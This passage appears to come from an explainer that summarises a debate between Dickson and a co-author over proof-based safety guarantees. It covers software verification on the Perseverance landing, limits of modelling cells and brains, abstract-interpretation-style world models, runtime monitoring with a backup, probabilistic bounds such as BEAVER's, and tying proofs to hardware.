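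Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to verify that bugs in the onboard software wouldn't make it fail. They had no proof about the landing, or about what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

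Biology is much harder to model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A precise simulation would also need detailed data about its starting point. Google needed years of work and 1.4 petabytes of data to map about a millionth of a human brain.

The co-author replies that a world model can be imprecise as long as it includes everything that can really happen, as an interval does in abstract interpretation. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature.

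The co-author suggests showing that a virus can't infect people by checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This wouldn't require simulating a whole body. It would reject some useful gene therapies, much as a sound analyser raises false alarms. The check also covers only entry into cells, and Dickson mentions other ways a DNA sequence could cause harm.

The comparison with abstract interpretation has a weakness. An analyser's designers can prove that its intervals cover every possible result, because arithmetic has an exact definition. Engineers have no such definition of everything a cell or a power grid might do, so they have to judge from experiments whether their model leaves anything out. A proof based on that model can't be more reliable than this judgement.

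The co-author therefore recommends monitoring the system while it runs. If the sensors show something that the world model rules out, a cautious backup takes over. This helps only if the backup has time to act, for example by slowing a drone that has drifted off course before it collides with something.

Dickson also thinks that supporters of the framework promise a failure rate of zero. The co-author denies this and says that a guarantee can be a proved limit on a probability, for example that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C. BEAVER's bounds are guarantees of this type, but BEAVER can read the probabilities it needs from the language model, while engineers have to estimate a physical system's probabilities.

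The two sides disagree less about software. Dickson considers code verification worthwhile, particularly for the software that runs power plants and water treatment. The co-author thinks securing such software would be valuable even if the approach never worked for physical systems, and argues that the wider approach deserves serious investment without claiming that it will succeed.

Dickson's last objection is that even a correct proof may not describe the user's machine, which could contain a defect or a hidden backdoor. The co-author proposes tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. Tying a proof to a program is easier than tying it to a machine, because a computer can calculate the program's cryptographic fingerprint and run the program only if the fingerprint matches the one in the proof. The user still has to trust the computer that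 makes the comparison.
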